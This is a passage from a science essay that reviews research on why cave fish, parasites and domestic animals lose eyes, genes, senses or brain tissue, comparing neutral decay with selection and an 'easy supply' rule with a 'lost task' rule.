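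In a separate test, Protas, Conrad and colleagues bred fish from Pachón cave with surface fish, then bred the offspring with each other (*Regressive Evolution in the Mexican Cave Tetra, Astyanax mexicanus*, 2007). Each of the 539 grandchildren inherited a different mixture of cave and surface DNA. If grandchildren with cave DNA at a particular place on a chromosome tend to have smaller eyes, then a gene near that place probably affects eye size.

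Protas and colleagues found 12 such places for the size of the eye or its lens. Six of them also seemed to affect jaws, teeth or taste buds, as the hedgehog explanation predicts. The other six did not, and they accounted for more of the inherited variation in eye size (23%, against 9%). Grandchildren with small eyes showed little or no tendency to have larger jaws or more taste buds, although Yamamoto's group found such a link in other hybrids. Better feeding may explain part of the eye loss, but probably not all.

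A similar argument concerns the lateral line, a system of receptors in a fish's skin that detect moving water. Many cave fish swim towards a vibrating object, which could be a struggling insect. They have receptors in the skin over the empty eye socket, where surface fish have none. At two places on the chromosomes, cave DNA was associated with smaller eyes, more of these receptors and a stronger attraction to vibration. *Evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors promotes eye regression* (2012) therefore proposed that selection for finding food by vibration also reduced the eyes.

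Borowsky (2013), in *Eye regression in blind Astyanax cavefish*, objected that the data did not show that a single gene was responsible. A stretch of chromosome large enough to detect in a cross can contain many genes, and researchers had mapped many other traits to the same two places. The title of his reply suggests the reverse order, with eye loss making it easier for the receptors to evolve.

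### The direction of genetic effects

Protas and colleagues also used their cross to test for neutral decay. At each place on the chromosomes, they checked whether the cave fish's DNA increased or decreased a trait, including the number of dark pigment cells in the skin.

| Trait | Places where cave DNA reduces it | Places where cave DNA increases it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of eye or lens | 12 | 0 |
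| Number of pigment cells | 8 | 5 |

If eye size had stopped mattering when the fish entered the caves, mutations that made the eyes slightly larger could have spread by chance as easily as those that made them smaller, and the cave fish should carry some of each. Selection for smaller eyes would have removed the mutations that enlarged them. If both kinds were equally common, the chance of finding 12 reductions out of 12 would be one in 4,096. The pigment results are mixed, as one would expect if selection was not acting directly on pigment.

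However, mutations that enlarge eyes are probably rarer than mutations that shrink them, because most random changes do damage. If nine out of ten mutations that affect eye size reduce it, 12 out of 12 would do so by chance 28% of the time, even without selection. Culver and colleagues object that the pattern may reflect the kinds of mutation that arise.

The comparison with pigment was meant to deal with this problem, because random mutations should damage pigment too. If the direction of a gene's effect were unrelated to the trait it affected, a split at least as uneven as the one in the table would still occur about 4% of the time. That is fairly weak evidence, and the five increases in pigment may have another explanation, since some fish and amphibians turn darker when they cannot see. *A pleiotropic interaction between vision loss and hypermelanism in Astyanax mexicanus* (Gross, Powers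 and colleagues, 2016) re-examined the fish from the 2007 cross and found 11 that were among the darkest and had some of the smallest eyes.

They then bred 129 more hybrids. The ten that were darker than any ordinary surface fish all had deformed eyes, and they behaved like blind cave fish in a bowl that was half black and half white. Some cave DNA may therefore add pigment only because it makes a hybrid blind, which would make the mixed pigment results a poor standard of comparison. The direction of effects is what we would expect if selection had reduced the eyes, but it cannot rule out neutral decay.

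### The energy cost of vision

The most obvious reason for selection against eyes is that they use energy. Protas and colleagues pointed out that earlier biologists had considered only the energy needed to grow an eye, which is small. Running it takes much more. A retina uses about 50% more oxygen in the dark than in the light, because its light-sensing cells have to maintain an electrical charge until light arrives. Each day the retina also replaces about a tenth of the discs that hold its light-sensitive pigment.

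Researchers spent several years building equipment that could measure all the energy vision uses. They removed eyes and brains from surface fish and cave fish, kept the organs alive by flushing artificial blood over them, and compared their oxygen use, according to Milius in *Loss of vision meant energy savings for cavefish*. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015), in *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, counted the energy used by both the eyes and the optic tectum, the part of the brain that processes what the eyes detect. They calculated that vision takes 15% of a 1-gram surface fish's resting energy use but only 5% of an 8.5-gram fish's, because eyes and brains grow more slowly than the rest of the body.

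A cave fish's eyes stop growing within days of fertilisation, so the fish avoids spending energy on them in youth, when they would need the most. Even so, Jeffery told Milius that he would have expected a larger saving if energy were the main reason for eye loss. In an earlier experiment, described in *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism*, Moran, Softley and Warrant (2014) found that cave fish saved more energy by losing their circadian rhythm in metabolism than by losing their eyes. Surface fish use more oxygen during the day than at night, even in constant darkness, but Pachón cave fish do not. With each kind in its natural lighting, the cave fish used 27% less energy than the surface fish.

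Using 5% to 15% less energy at rest is still a large enough advantage for selection to act on, if energy limits how many young a fish can produce. Moran and colleagues showed that eyes use a lot of energy by measuring oxygen consumption, but they didn't test whether blind fish leave more descendants.

Cave-dwelling electric fish are a possible counterexample. *Eigenmannia*, a South American fish, finds its way with an electric field that can take up to a quarter of its energy. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* describes a cave population that has lost its eyes but produces stronger fields than its surface relatives, and concludes that these fish have enough food and probably lost their eyes through neutral decay. But even when food is short, a fish living in the dark might do well to keep spending energy on its electric sense and stop spending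 it on eyes it can't use.

### Selection and migration

Floods sometimes wash surface fish into the caves, and if they breed there they bring in working genes for eyes. Cartwright, Schwartz and colleagues (2017), in *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish*, calculated how strong selection would have to be to overcome this inflow of genes.

Let q be the frequency of a gene variant that causes blindness in the cave, and Q its frequency on the surface. A fraction m of the breeding fish in each generation come from the surface, so migration lowers q by about m(q − Q). If fish with two copies of the variant leave 1 + s times as many offspring as fish with none, and one copy gives half the advantage, selection raises q by about

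s·q(1 − q)/2

per generation. The variant becomes more common until the two effects balance. At q = 0.5, with a surface frequency of 1%, they balance when s is about four times m. To keep the variant at 99%, s has to be about 200 times m, because few surface variants are then left for selection to remove while migrants keep bringing in more.

The full model also includes mutation. The table assumes that it disables one working copy in a million per generation.

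| Share of breeding fish that come from the surface | Frequency of the variant without selection | Advantage needed to reach 50% | Advantage needed to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% | None | 0.02% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 0.004% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 0.04% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 0.4% | 25% |

Without selection, blindness variants can become common in a cave only if migrants from the surface are about as rare as new mutations. If more surface fish arrive, they bring in working genes faster than mutation breaks them. Cartwright and colleagues estimated that blindness in the Mexican tetra needed a selective advantage of at least 0.5%, and perhaps as much as 50%.

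A variant that works only in two copies needs a larger advantage to become common, because while it is rare, nearly all its carriers have one copy and gain nothing from it. Once it is common, keeping it at 99% takes a smaller advantage than the table gives, because a fish with even one surface copy can see and gets none of the benefit. Protas and colleagues found that most cave variants in their cross had an intermediate effect in a single copy, which makes the table's assumption reasonable.

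The model treats the population as infinite and so mostly leaves out genetic drift, although the authors found that drift mattered only in a limited range of conditions. The model also doesn't distinguish between reasons a blindness variant might be an advantage, such as saving energy or also giving the fish a better jaw. The calculation is therefore evidence for selection, but not for either explanation of it.

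Biologists have measured such selection directly in another cave animal, the small shrimp-like crustacean *Gammarus minus*, by comparing adults that had found a mate with adults that had not. According to *Parallel reduction in expression, but no loss of functional constraint*, mated animals tended to have larger eyes than unmated ones in springs, and smaller eyes in caves. Nobody knows why small eyes help the cave animals.

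### Genes that decay after the eye

The evidence for neutral decay is much stronger for the genes used in seeing than for the eye itself. Brownstein, Policarpo and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Evolution in Amblyopsid Cavefishes*, studied a family of North American fish that includes several blind cave species. They looked for disabling mutations in 88 vision genes, such as those for lens proteins and light-sensitive pigments. At most 3% of these genes were disabled in related surface species, compared with 10% to 48% in the blind cave fish.

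Mutations had disabled different genes in different cave fish, or the same gene in different ways. Brownstein and colleagues concluded that at least four lineages had entered caves and lost their sight separately. Chance could easily produce this variety of mutations, since a fish that cannot see has no more use for one of these genes than for another. The Ozark cavefish, the species with the most pseudogenes, also seems to have lived in caves longest, for roughly 750,000 generations. That estimate is not independent evidence for neutral decay, because the researchers assumed neutral decay to calculate it.

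The Mexican tetra's cave populations are just as blind, but its reference genome has only one pseudogene among the light-related genes. At Brownstein and colleagues' mutation rate, neutral decay would disable a typical gene about once in a million generations. It should have disabled about two of the 88 genes after 20,000 generations and about 14 after 175,000. One pseudogene therefore fits a short stay in the caves, or a longer one during which surface fish kept bringing in intact copies. In either case, the cave populations lost their eyes before most of the genes for seeing had decayed.

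The two kinds of fish may be at an early and a late stage of the same process. Changes in development, probably helped by selection, stop the eye from growing. Genes used only in the eye then have no function, and mutations slowly disable them. Most of the 25 broken genes in the Ozark cavefish could therefore have broken long after its eyes had gone, although a biologist who examined only that fish might conclude that the broken genes had caused the eye loss.

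Pigment genes show which genes escape neutral decay. *A Splicing Mutation in mitfa is Involved in the Depigmentation of Cavefish* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares *Triplophysa rosa*, a blind, colourless fish from China, with a surface relative. The table gives the rate of protein-changing mutations divided by the rate of silent ones. This ratio is near 1 when selection no longer protects a protein.

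| Genes | Surface fish | Cave fish |
|---|---|---|
| 17 used mainly for pigment | 0.251 | 0.547 |
| 58 used for pigment and other functions | 0.186 | 0.246 |

Purifying selection on the genes used mainly for pigment had clearly weakened. For the genes with other functions, the difference between the two fish was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues also found a mutation that removes 21 amino acids from the protein that controls many of the pigment genes. In zebrafish, the shortened protein was much worse at restoring pigment than the complete one.

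Even pigment loss may not be wholly neutral in the Mexican tetra. Culver and colleagues review evidence that selection favoured broken versions of *oca2*, a gene for making dark pigment, in several cave populations. When researchers disabled the gene in surface fish, the fish were white and slept less. Sleeping less might leave more time to look for food, but nobody has shown that it helps fish in a cave.

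### The same regions in separate caves

At least two separate lineages of surface tetras gave rise to blind cave fish. If they lost their eyes by chance, and many different genes could be involved, the two lineages should usually have changed in different parts of the genome. In *Cave evolution on repeat*, Richards, Moran and colleagues (2026) crossed surface fish with fish from three caves, two with fish from one lineage and the third with fish from another, and examined more than 1,300 of their grandchildren.

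About 43% of the chromosome regions that affected eye size did so in both lineages, or up to 56% when the researchers included earlier crosses. For sleep and feeding, the overlap was between 25% and 33%. This overlap makes pure chance a less likely explanation, but it is weaker evidence than the repeated loss of the same two pheromone receptors in the worms, because each region contains many genes and a few genes with large effects might turn up in any search for changes in eye size.

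The search for particular genes was less successful. Of the 2,433 genes across all the regions linked to the studied traits, only two showed signs of recent selection in all three cave populations but not in surface fish, and neither was in an eye-size region. Selection may therefore have acted on different genes within the same region in different caves. An earlier genome study, *Selection-driven trait loss in independently evolved cavefish populations* (2023), found signs of selection across cave populations in genes linked to lost traits, including eyes.

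Richards and colleagues also found little overlap between the regions for eye size and those for sleep, feeding and body fat. Only one region affected both eyes and sleep, and none affected both eyes and feeding. This counts against the idea that a few genes changed the whole animal at once. However, they did not measure jaws, taste buds or attraction to vibration, the traits in the main explanations of eye loss as a side effect.

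Cave fish may have lost their eyes so often because all the caves are equally dark. Food, flooding and other animals differ from one cave to the next, and the genetics of feeding and sleep also differ more between caves than the genetics of eye loss.

### What cave fish gained

Cave fish find food in the dark better than surface fish do. They have more taste buds and can detect amino acids at lower concentrations. Among both cave and surface fish tested in the dark, those attracted to vibration struck at prey more often than those that were not.

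Cave fish have a smaller optic tectum than surface fish, but *Trade-offs in cavefish sensory capacity* lists larger olfactory bulbs, which process smell, and a larger hypothalamus, which helps to control appetite. Because some regions are smaller and others larger, weighing the whole brain would miss much of the change.

Blind tetras have also kept some ability to detect light. *Expression of extraocular opsin genes and light-dependent basal activity of blind cavefish* reports that the genes for light-sensitive proteins used in seeing are much less active than in surface fish, but that several genes for other light-sensitive proteins still work. Nautilus' *This Blind Cave-Dwelling Fish May Be the Key to Understanding Brain Evolution* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers switched the lights on and off every five minutes. Surface fish became very active in the dark, and cave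 fish in the light. In one part of the brain, cells that responded to darkness in surface fish responded to light in cave fish. Avoiding light may keep cave fish away from cave entrances, where there are more predators.

Blind tetras have better taste and touch, which don't require a model of the environment, but they also learn the layout of their surroundings. In 2004, Theresa Burt de Perera reported that they could learn the order of a series of landmarks, which they detected with the lateral line. When she changed the order, the fish swam faster, as they do in an unfamiliar place, so they must have remembered the old order.

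The Pachón fish seem to have lost their daily rhythm in energy use. This rhythm is a model of day and night that lets surface fish prepare before the light changes, but in a cave the light never changes. Mori's flies kept their daily rhythm, perhaps because they had spent far fewer generations without light.

### Scarce food and missing light

Nobody feeds or protects wild cave fish. Even when food is plentiful, they have to find it themselves in complete darkness. They live largely on bat droppings and on waste that floods wash in during the rainy season. When food arrives, they eat as much as they can and store it as fat. Charles Breder, who studied tetras in one of the caves in the 1940s, doubted that they were short of food, and few researchers have measured how much there is.

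These fish therefore lost a major sense, and much of the brain tissue that served it, even though no host or keeper maintained them. An eye always gives the same reading in a completely dark cave, so it is worth zero bits by Bergstrom and Lachmann's measure, however hard the fish has to work to survive. The loss fits Lankester's claim about uniform conditions but does not support his claim about easy living.

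A keeper who fed the fish might even have slowed the loss. If eyes disappeared because they used too much energy, plentiful food would have made that energy matter less, and fish with useless eyes would have bred almost as well as blind ones. Neutral decay could still have removed the eyes, but probably more slowly.

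## What parasites lose and keep, 2010 to 2026

Unlike a wild cave fish, a parasite gets food and shelter from a host, but the host also scratches it off, attacks it with its immune system or throws it out of the nest. Most parasites, or their offspring, eventually have to find another host. A tick that has fed on a deer drops to the ground, moults, and may wait months for another animal to pass. *Buchnera* faces neither problem, because aphids benefit from it and pass it to their young.

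Parasites can therefore help us choose between two rules about which abilities an organism loses. Under the easy-supply rule, which is close to Lankester's easy-living claim, an organism tends to lose its abilities when another organism provides its food and shelter. Under the lost-task rule, it loses the abilities whose tasks have disappeared and keeps those it still needs. Both rules predict that a parasite will lose what it once used to get food, but only the lost-task rule predicts that it will keep the senses and behaviour it uses to find hosts and survive their defences.

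### The body louse

The human body louse feeds only on human blood. It lays its eggs in clothing and feeds one to five times a day, according to *Genomic Approaches to Uncovering the Coevolutionary History of Parasitic Lice*. *Genome sequences of the human body louse and its primary endosymbiont* (Kirkness, Haas and colleagues, 2010) gave biologists an early look at the genes of an animal that never lives apart from its host. *Characterization of the human head louse nit sheath* reports a genome of 108 million bases, with 10,773 protein-coding genes. A fruit fly has about 14,000 genes, so the louse has kept most of an insect's usual genes.

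Lice have far fewer genes for smell receptors than fruit flies, which have about 60. *The assembled and annotated genome of the pigeon louse Columbicola columbae* counts 10 in the body louse and 13 in the pigeon louse, and suggests that selection on the senses relaxed because a louse's surroundings hardly change. But a louse also has food within reach and usually changes hosts when two hosts touch, so it seldom has to find one from a distance. Either explanation could account for its small set of receptors.

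Comparing lice with one another is more informative because they all feed on their hosts, so easy food cannot explain the differences between them. *Chromosome-level genome of the poultry shaft louse Menopon gallinae* reports that lice on mammals have fewer genes for smell and taste than lice on birds, but similar genes for digestion and immunity. The pigeon louse is a partial exception, with nearly as few smell receptors as the body louse, which lives on humans.

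### Ants that live in other ants' nests

Ants organise much of their social life by smell, and their ancestors gained hundreds of smell receptors as their societies became more complex. Inquiline ants live permanently in the colonies of closely related ants, whose workers feed them and raise their young. The inquilines do not gather food, care for young or defend the nest.

*Relaxed selection underlies genome erosion in socially parasitic ant species* (Schrader, Pan and colleagues, 2021) compares three inquilines with their hosts, leaf-cutting ants of the genus *Acromyrmex*. The parasites separated from their hosts recently, *A. insinuator* about a million years ago and the ancestor of the other two about 2.5 million years ago. The table gives the number of receptor genes in each species and the change in the share of the brain devoted to smell. The counts of taste receptor genes include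 incomplete genes.

| Species | Way of life | Smell receptors | Taste receptors | Smell lobes, compared with host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A. echinatior* | Host, Panama | 456 | 69 | (host) |
| *A. insinuator* | Inquiline of *A. echinatior* | 424 | 66 | 15% smaller |
| *A. heyeri* | Host, Uruguay | 467 | 69 | (host) |
| *A. charruanus* | Inquiline of *A. heyeri* | 429 | 69 | 12% smaller |
| *Pseudoatta argentina* | Inquiline of *A. heyeri* | 263 | 31 | 38% smaller |

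The brain figures are preliminary because the researchers could scan only one ant of each species, but the gene counts are more reliable. All three inquilines had fewer smell receptors than their hosts, but only *P. argentina* had lost many taste receptors. Two other gene families, which help make the ants' outer covering and its waxy coating, were about the same size in every species.

The missing smell receptors came disproportionately from groups that had expanded in leaf-cutting ants. In one such group, free-living leaf-cutters have 11 to 18 genes, the inquilines have 1 to 10, and related fungus-growing ants with smaller and simpler colonies have 1 to 4. This fits the lost-task rule, because the receptor groups that expanded with complex societies were the most likely to shrink when the ants stopped doing the work of those societies. Inquilines still have to find and enter a host colony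 and induce its workers to raise inquiline young, and even *P. argentina* has 263 smell receptors left.

Schrader and colleagues also tested whether selection had relaxed across the genome. They started from the ratio of protein-changing to silent mutations, as the study of pigment genes in cave fish did. A rise in this ratio may mean either that selection has stopped protecting a gene or that selection is favouring new versions of it. The test they used raises the ratios found in free-living ants to a power, k, and finds the k that best fits the parasites' ratios. If k is below 1, low ratios rise towards 1 and high ratios fall towards it, as expected if both kinds of selection had weakened. With k = 0.5, for example, a ratio of 0.1 becomes 0.32.

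The best-fitting k was below 1 in 82% of 3,616 genes, but for most of them the change was small. Only 233 genes passed a statistical test for relaxed selection in at least one parasite lineage, and another 102 passed the test for stronger selection.

The inquilines' small populations could have produced much of this pattern. Inquilines are rare and often inbreed. The researchers estimated from the DNA of two ants per species that *A. insinuator* has consistently had a smaller effective population size than its host, though they had suitable samples for only one host-parasite pair. Selection in such a small population could be slightly relaxed even on genes the ants still need.

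Drift alone would not affect smell receptors more than other genes. However, these genes lie in long rows of near-copies, which easily lose genes when two copies pair up by mistake. This arrangement is probably not the whole explanation either, because taste receptors lie in similar rows and two of the inquilines kept nearly all of them.

*A. charruanus* and *P. argentina* are a good test of the easy-supply rule because the same host species feeds and houses both. *A. charruanus* has 8% fewer smell receptors than the host, and *P. argentina* has 44% fewer. Uniform conditions do not explain the difference either, because *P. argentina* lives over a wider area and also parasitises a second ant species. Its body and behaviour are more specialised than those of *A. charruanus*, but Schrader and colleagues could only speculate about why the two diverged so much.

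### Ants that raid for workers

Slave-making ants steal the young of other ants. The stolen ants grow up in the raiders' nest, where they gather food and care for the raiders' young. The raiders still have to find colonies and fight their way in.

In *Convergent Loss of Chemoreceptors across Independent Origins of Slave-Making in Ants* (2021), Jongepier, Séguret and colleagues sequenced eight species: three slave-makers, their three hosts, and two relatives that are neither. The three slave-makers evolved this way of life independently.

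| | Three slave-makers | Five other species |
|---|---|---|
| Smell receptor genes | 308–315 | 403–421 |
| Taste receptor genes | 41–52 | 91–128 |

The researchers had predicted that slave-makers would lose taste receptors, which ants use to assess food, because host workers do the foraging. The slave-makers lost about half of these receptors, which supports the prediction. Host workers also forage for the inquilines, but two of the three inquilines have nearly as many taste receptors as their hosts. Evidently, not every lineage that has its food delivered loses these genes quickly.

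Jongepier and colleagues then asked whether the three slave-makers had lost the same receptors. They sorted the smell receptors into 307 groups of closely related genes. Each slave-maker had lost genes in roughly a quarter of the groups. If the losses were independent, all three species would have lost genes in about five of the same groups (307 × ¼ × ¼ × ¼), but the actual number was 18. For taste receptors, independent losses would have affected all three species in 10 or 11 of 72 groups. The researchers found 13, which is not significantly more.

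One explanation is that some smell receptors had become harmful. A slave-maker that can tell its own kind from strangers might reject the host workers it depends on. Ant workers seldom lay eggs when there is a queen, but slave-maker workers often do, and a receptor for the queen's scent might stop them. Similarly, the laboratory worms that lost their crowding receptors did better without a signal that had become misleading.

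The excess might have a simpler cause. The calculation assumes that every group is equally likely to lose a gene, but if some receptors are useful only for caring for young, all three lineages could lose them even if the loss brought no benefit. Jongepier and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot reconstruct how selection acted on genes that no longer exist.

They could, however, use the same kind of test as Schrader and colleagues on the surviving receptors. In receptor groups where at least two slave-makers had lost genes, selection on the remaining genes was weaker, which suggests that some of these are decaying too. But only three groups of smell receptors and two of taste receptors showed relaxed selection in all three slave-makers, and many receptors were under stronger selection in slave-makers than in their hosts. The ants may use these receptors to recognise host species or to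 communicate during raids. Small populations cannot easily explain these results, because drift makes selection less effective and has no tendency to remove the same receptors in three separate lineages.

### Two microbes with drastic losses

*Mycobacterium leprae*, the leprosy bacillus, lives inside human cells, including those that wrap around nerves. In 2001, Stewart Cole and colleagues reported that its genome has about 1,600 working genes and 1,100 pseudogenes. The tuberculosis bacillus, a close relative, has about 4,000 genes and very few pseudogenes, although it also lives inside human cells and feeds on them.

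The leprosy bacillus, *M. leprae*, has lost many of the genes for breaking down food and for living without much oxygen, along with genes that controlled them. The tuberculosis bacillus uses 13 sigma factors to start copying different sets of genes, but only four of these still work in *M. leprae*. It has kept most of its pathways for making amino acids, even though a human cell contains plenty of them. It also makes a fatty molecule that helps it attach to nerve tissue.

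The difference between the two bacteria is hard to explain by easy food, but it may not have much to do with tasks either. The tuberculosis bacillus may face more varied conditions than the leprosy bacillus, because it has to survive in lumps of damaged lung tissue where oxygen is scarce. But leprosy strains from different continents have almost identical DNA, which suggests that their ancestral population was once very small. Drift could have spread many broken genes at that time, including broken copies of genes that were still useful.

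*Sukunaarchaeum*, an archaeon from the sea, has lost even more. Harada, Nishimura and colleagues found its DNA while studying a single-celled plankton, and described the organism in *A cellular entity retaining only its replicative core* (2025). Its genome has 238,000 bases, less than half as many as the smallest archaeal genome known before. It has only 189 genes, according to Europa Press' *Descubren un microorganismo con solo 189 genes que desafía los límites* (2026).

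*Sukunaarchaeum* has almost no recognisable genes for making nutrients or energy. More than half of its genome is for copying its DNA and making proteins, according to Quanta Magazine's *A Cell So Minimal That It Challenges Definitions of Life* (2025). Cockerill's *Microbe Discovered With One of The Smallest Genomes on Record* (2026) explains that another quarter codes for large proteins in the cell membrane. Similar proteins help the only other known parasitic archaea invade their hosts.

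The insect endosymbiont *Carsonella* has an even smaller genome than *Sukunaarchaeum* and has kept very different genes, though both microbes depend almost completely on other organisms. This may be because they still have different tasks to perform. *Carsonella* has lost much of its ability to reproduce on its own, but it makes nutrients for its insect, which therefore benefits from supporting it. *Sukunaarchaeum* seems to offer its host nothing, which is why biologists think it is a parasite, and a parasite has to handle its own replication.

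That interpretation is tentative. Nobody has yet seen *Sukunaarchaeum* under a microscope or identified its host. The microbial ecologist Puri López-García told Quanta Magazine that some of its unfamiliar genes might be metabolic genes that have changed beyond recognition, though the magazine calls this a slim possibility.

### Finding hosts and evading them

Some parasites have gained senses. Witchweed, *Striga hermonthica*, is an African plant that attaches to the roots of maize and sorghum and takes their water and nutrients. Its seedlings die within days if they do not reach a root. The seeds can lie in the soil for more than ten years until they detect strigolactones, chemicals that roots release.

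In 2015, several research groups traced this ability to a family of receptors that help control germination. Thale cress, a small weed that plant geneticists often study, has one gene for the original receptor, KAI2. Witchweed has 11 related genes, and some of the receptors they code for respond to extremely small amounts of strigolactone. The easy-supply rule does not predict this, but a parasitic plant that germinates in the wrong place dies before it can take anything from a host.

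*Trypanosoma brucei*, the single-celled parasite that causes sleeping sickness, lives in the blood of mammals, where sugar is always available, and has elaborate machinery for escaping the immune system. Once the immune system recognises the parasites' protein coat, it kills most of them, but a few have already switched to a different coat, and these multiply. The genome contains some 2,000 genes and gene fragments for coats. Most are pseudogenes, or broken genes, but the parasite can combine pieces of them into working genes, so counting them as losses would greatly overstate what it has lost.

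Tsetse flies carry *T. brucei* from one mammal to another. The fly contains little sugar, so the parasite gets energy there from amino acids, which requires a fully working mitochondrion. It hardly uses this ability in the mammal's blood, but it has to keep the genes for it because its descendants will need them in the next fly.

Two close relatives no longer use tsetse flies. *T. evansi* travels on the mouthparts of other biting flies, and *T. equiperdum* passes between horses when they mate. Both have lost some or all of their mitochondrial DNA, but they can still change their surface coats. All three parasites have a steady supply of sugar in the blood, so the lost-task rule explains the difference much better than the easy-supply rule does. It is uncertain whether the two relatives stopped using tsetse flies before or after they lost the DNA. A parasite that lost it by accident could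 no longer live in a tsetse fly, so its descendants would survive only if they could spread another way.

### Cowbirds and memory

Brown-headed cowbirds lay their eggs in other birds' nests and leave the hosts to raise the young. Only the females search for nests. They often find a nest at least a day before laying in it, so they have to remember where it is. Both sexes grow up on food from foster parents, so the easy-supply rule does not predict a difference in their memories.

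In 1993, David Sherry and colleagues found that the hippocampus, which birds use for spatial memory, was larger relative to the rest of the forebrain in female brown-headed cowbirds than in males. They found no such difference in red-winged blackbirds or common grackles, relatives that raise their own young. Juan Carlos Reboreda, Nicola Clayton and Alex Kacelnik reported a similar comparison of three South American species in 1996.

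| Species | Who searches for host nests | Sex with the larger hippocampus |
|---|---|---|
| Shiny cowbird | Females | Females |
| Screaming cowbird | Both sexes | No difference |
| Bay-winged cowbird | Neither (it raises its own young) | No difference |

The hippocampus was also larger in the two parasitic species than in the bay-winged cowbird, as one would expect if finding nests maintains this brain tissue.

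A 2016 study by Mélanie Guigueno, Scott MacDougall-Shackleton and Sherry replicated only part of the 1993 result. It again found a larger hippocampus in female brown-headed cowbirds than in males, but this time it found the same difference in red-winged blackbirds, whose females do not look for other birds' nests. The difference in size may therefore have nothing to do with parasitism. The study also found more new nerve cells in the hippocampus of female cowbirds than of males, and no such difference in blackbirds, which gives some support to the original idea.

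Memory tests have also given mixed results. The same three researchers and a colleague reported in 2014 that female cowbirds were better than males at returning to the one place out of 25 where they had found food a day earlier. In 2015 they reported that breeding males did better than breeding females on a touchscreen test of spatial memory. The food task seems much more like looking for a nest, but the touchscreen result shows that female cowbirds do not have better spatial memory in general.

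Female cowbirds also seem to anticipate when a nest will be ready. Hosts usually lay one egg a day, and a cowbird egg has the best chance if it is laid before they start incubating. In 2009, David White and colleagues showed captive females artificial nests on different days. The females preferred nests in which the number of eggs had increased in line with the days that had passed. To do this, a bird must remember the earlier count and know how a clutch normally grows, which means it has a small model of its environment.

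But cowbirds are only partly maintained by their hosts, because the adults find their own food. Parasitic cuckoos may show the opposite result. They have smaller brains for their body size than cuckoos that raise their own young, although the smaller brains may have evolved before the parasitism.

### Easy supply or a lost task

The lost-task rule fits these cases better, and it also explains why the easy-supply rule often seems right. When a host provides food, the parasite no longer has to find it, and abilities used only for that task may then decay. The parasite still has to find its next host and avoid attack, and for some parasites these tasks become harder because hosts evolve defences.

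The lost-task rule can be made to fit any finding, because we can always suppose that a gene the parasite has kept still has a task and that a missing gene's task has gone. The rule is informative only when researchers identify the task from the organism's way of life before they look at what it has kept. Sherry and colleagues did this for cowbirds, and Jongepier and colleagues did it for the taste receptors of slave-making ants. For *Sukunaarchaeum*, biologists instead inferred how it lives from its genes.

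Carefully identifying an organism's tasks is not enough to predict how much it will lose. Two lineages with the same keeper and the same tasks can end up with very different senses. As far as anyone knows, *A. charruanus* and *P. argentina* have much the same tasks, but one has lost far more of its sense of smell than the other. Population size and chance mutations probably contribute to such differences.

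## Brain size in domestic animals, remeasured 2020 to 2026

People feed, house and protect farm animals and pets, so these animals are the nearest thing in nature to a machine that people maintain. Many have smaller brains than their wild relatives. In 1988 the German zoologist Dieter Kruska reviewed decades of measurements, most of them by other researchers. According to the figures biologists usually quote from this review, pigs have brains about 34% smaller than wild boars of the same body size, dogs about 29% smaller than wolves, and sheep and cats about 24% smaller than their wild relatives. These figures seem to support the easy-supply rule. But since 2020, biologists have checked the old studies and measured many more skulls.

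### Where the old figures came from

Large animals tend to have large brains, so researchers had to allow for body size. Usually they weighed brains and bodies, plotted the logarithms against each other, and drew one line through the wild animals and another through the domestic ones. If the lines were parallel, the gap between them gave the difference in relative brain size. Other researchers estimated brain size by filling skulls with pellets, much as Darwin had done with his rabbits, and used skull length instead of body weight.

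In *The mammalian brain under domestication* (2022), Balcarcel, Geiger and colleagues went back to the original studies, many of which were in German and hard to find. The two methods often produced different results.

| Animal | Wild animals in the brain-mass study | Reduction in brain mass | Reduction in braincase volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 18 | 33.6% | 18.5% |
| Dogs | 78 | 28.8% | No usable result |
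| Sheep | 6 | 23.9% | 22–23% |
| Cats | 6 | 23.9% | 18% |
| Rats | 73 | 8.7% | 5.9% |

The pig figure depends partly on how Kruska treated body weight. He subtracted the weight of the intestines for wild boars, but a flat 45% of body weight for domestic pigs, to allow for their fat and organs. The sheep and cat figures are each based on six wild animals. For dogs, skull length is a poor guide to body size, because its relationship to brain volume differs between dogs and wolves.

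Not every kept animal has a smaller brain. A 1963 study of mice that had bred in laboratories for more than 100 years found no reduction in brain size. In 1996, Kruska reported a reduction of nearly 20% in farmed mink, but a 2009 study with larger samples found none. Balcarcel and colleagues concluded that individual figures may be wrong, but the evidence as a whole still supports a reduction in domestic mammals.

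### How a larger body can look like a smaller brain

Biologists often describe the relationship between brain and body as

brain mass = k × (body mass)^a.

Here k is relative brain size and a is the scaling exponent, which determines how quickly brain size increases with body size. Suppose breeders increase an animal's body mass by 50% and its brain stays the same size. Its relative brain size still falls, to 1.5^(−a) times what it was. The drop is 22% with an exponent of 0.6, which is in the range biologists find across species, and 10% with 0.25, which is more typical of adults within one species.

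The choice of exponent can change the result even more for rabbits. In 2018, Brusini and colleagues scanned the brains of eight wild and eight domestic rabbits and divided each brain's volume by the volume expected for the animal's weight. The average ratio for domestic rabbits was 0.22, less than half the 0.46 for wild ones, but the domestic rabbits weighed nearly four times as much. If the researchers used the common exponent of two-thirds, their figures imply that the domestic rabbits' brains were about 20% larger in volume. With an exponent of 0.25, the same brains would be about 15% smaller than expected for the rabbits' weight, close to the 13% reduction Fischer found in 1973 by weighing brains.

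Kruska's method avoids much of this problem because it takes the exponent from the animals themselves. But it doesn't account for fat. A pig that gains 20 kilograms of fat moves along the graph's body-weight axis but probably needs hardly any more brain.

### The wrong ancestors

Many of the old studies also compared domestic animals with the wrong wild ones. Lord, Larson and Karlsson (2020) pointed out in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that researchers had compared sheep with European wild sheep, which separated more than a million years ago from the closest living relatives of domestic sheep. Researchers had also compared horses with Przewalski's horses, which genetic work has since identified as descendants of early domestic horses, and alpacas with guanacos, although alpacas descend from vicuñas. When Balcarcel and colleagues compared alpacas with vicuñas, they found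 that the alpacas' braincases were 16.5% larger, perhaps because alpacas have interbred with larger animals.

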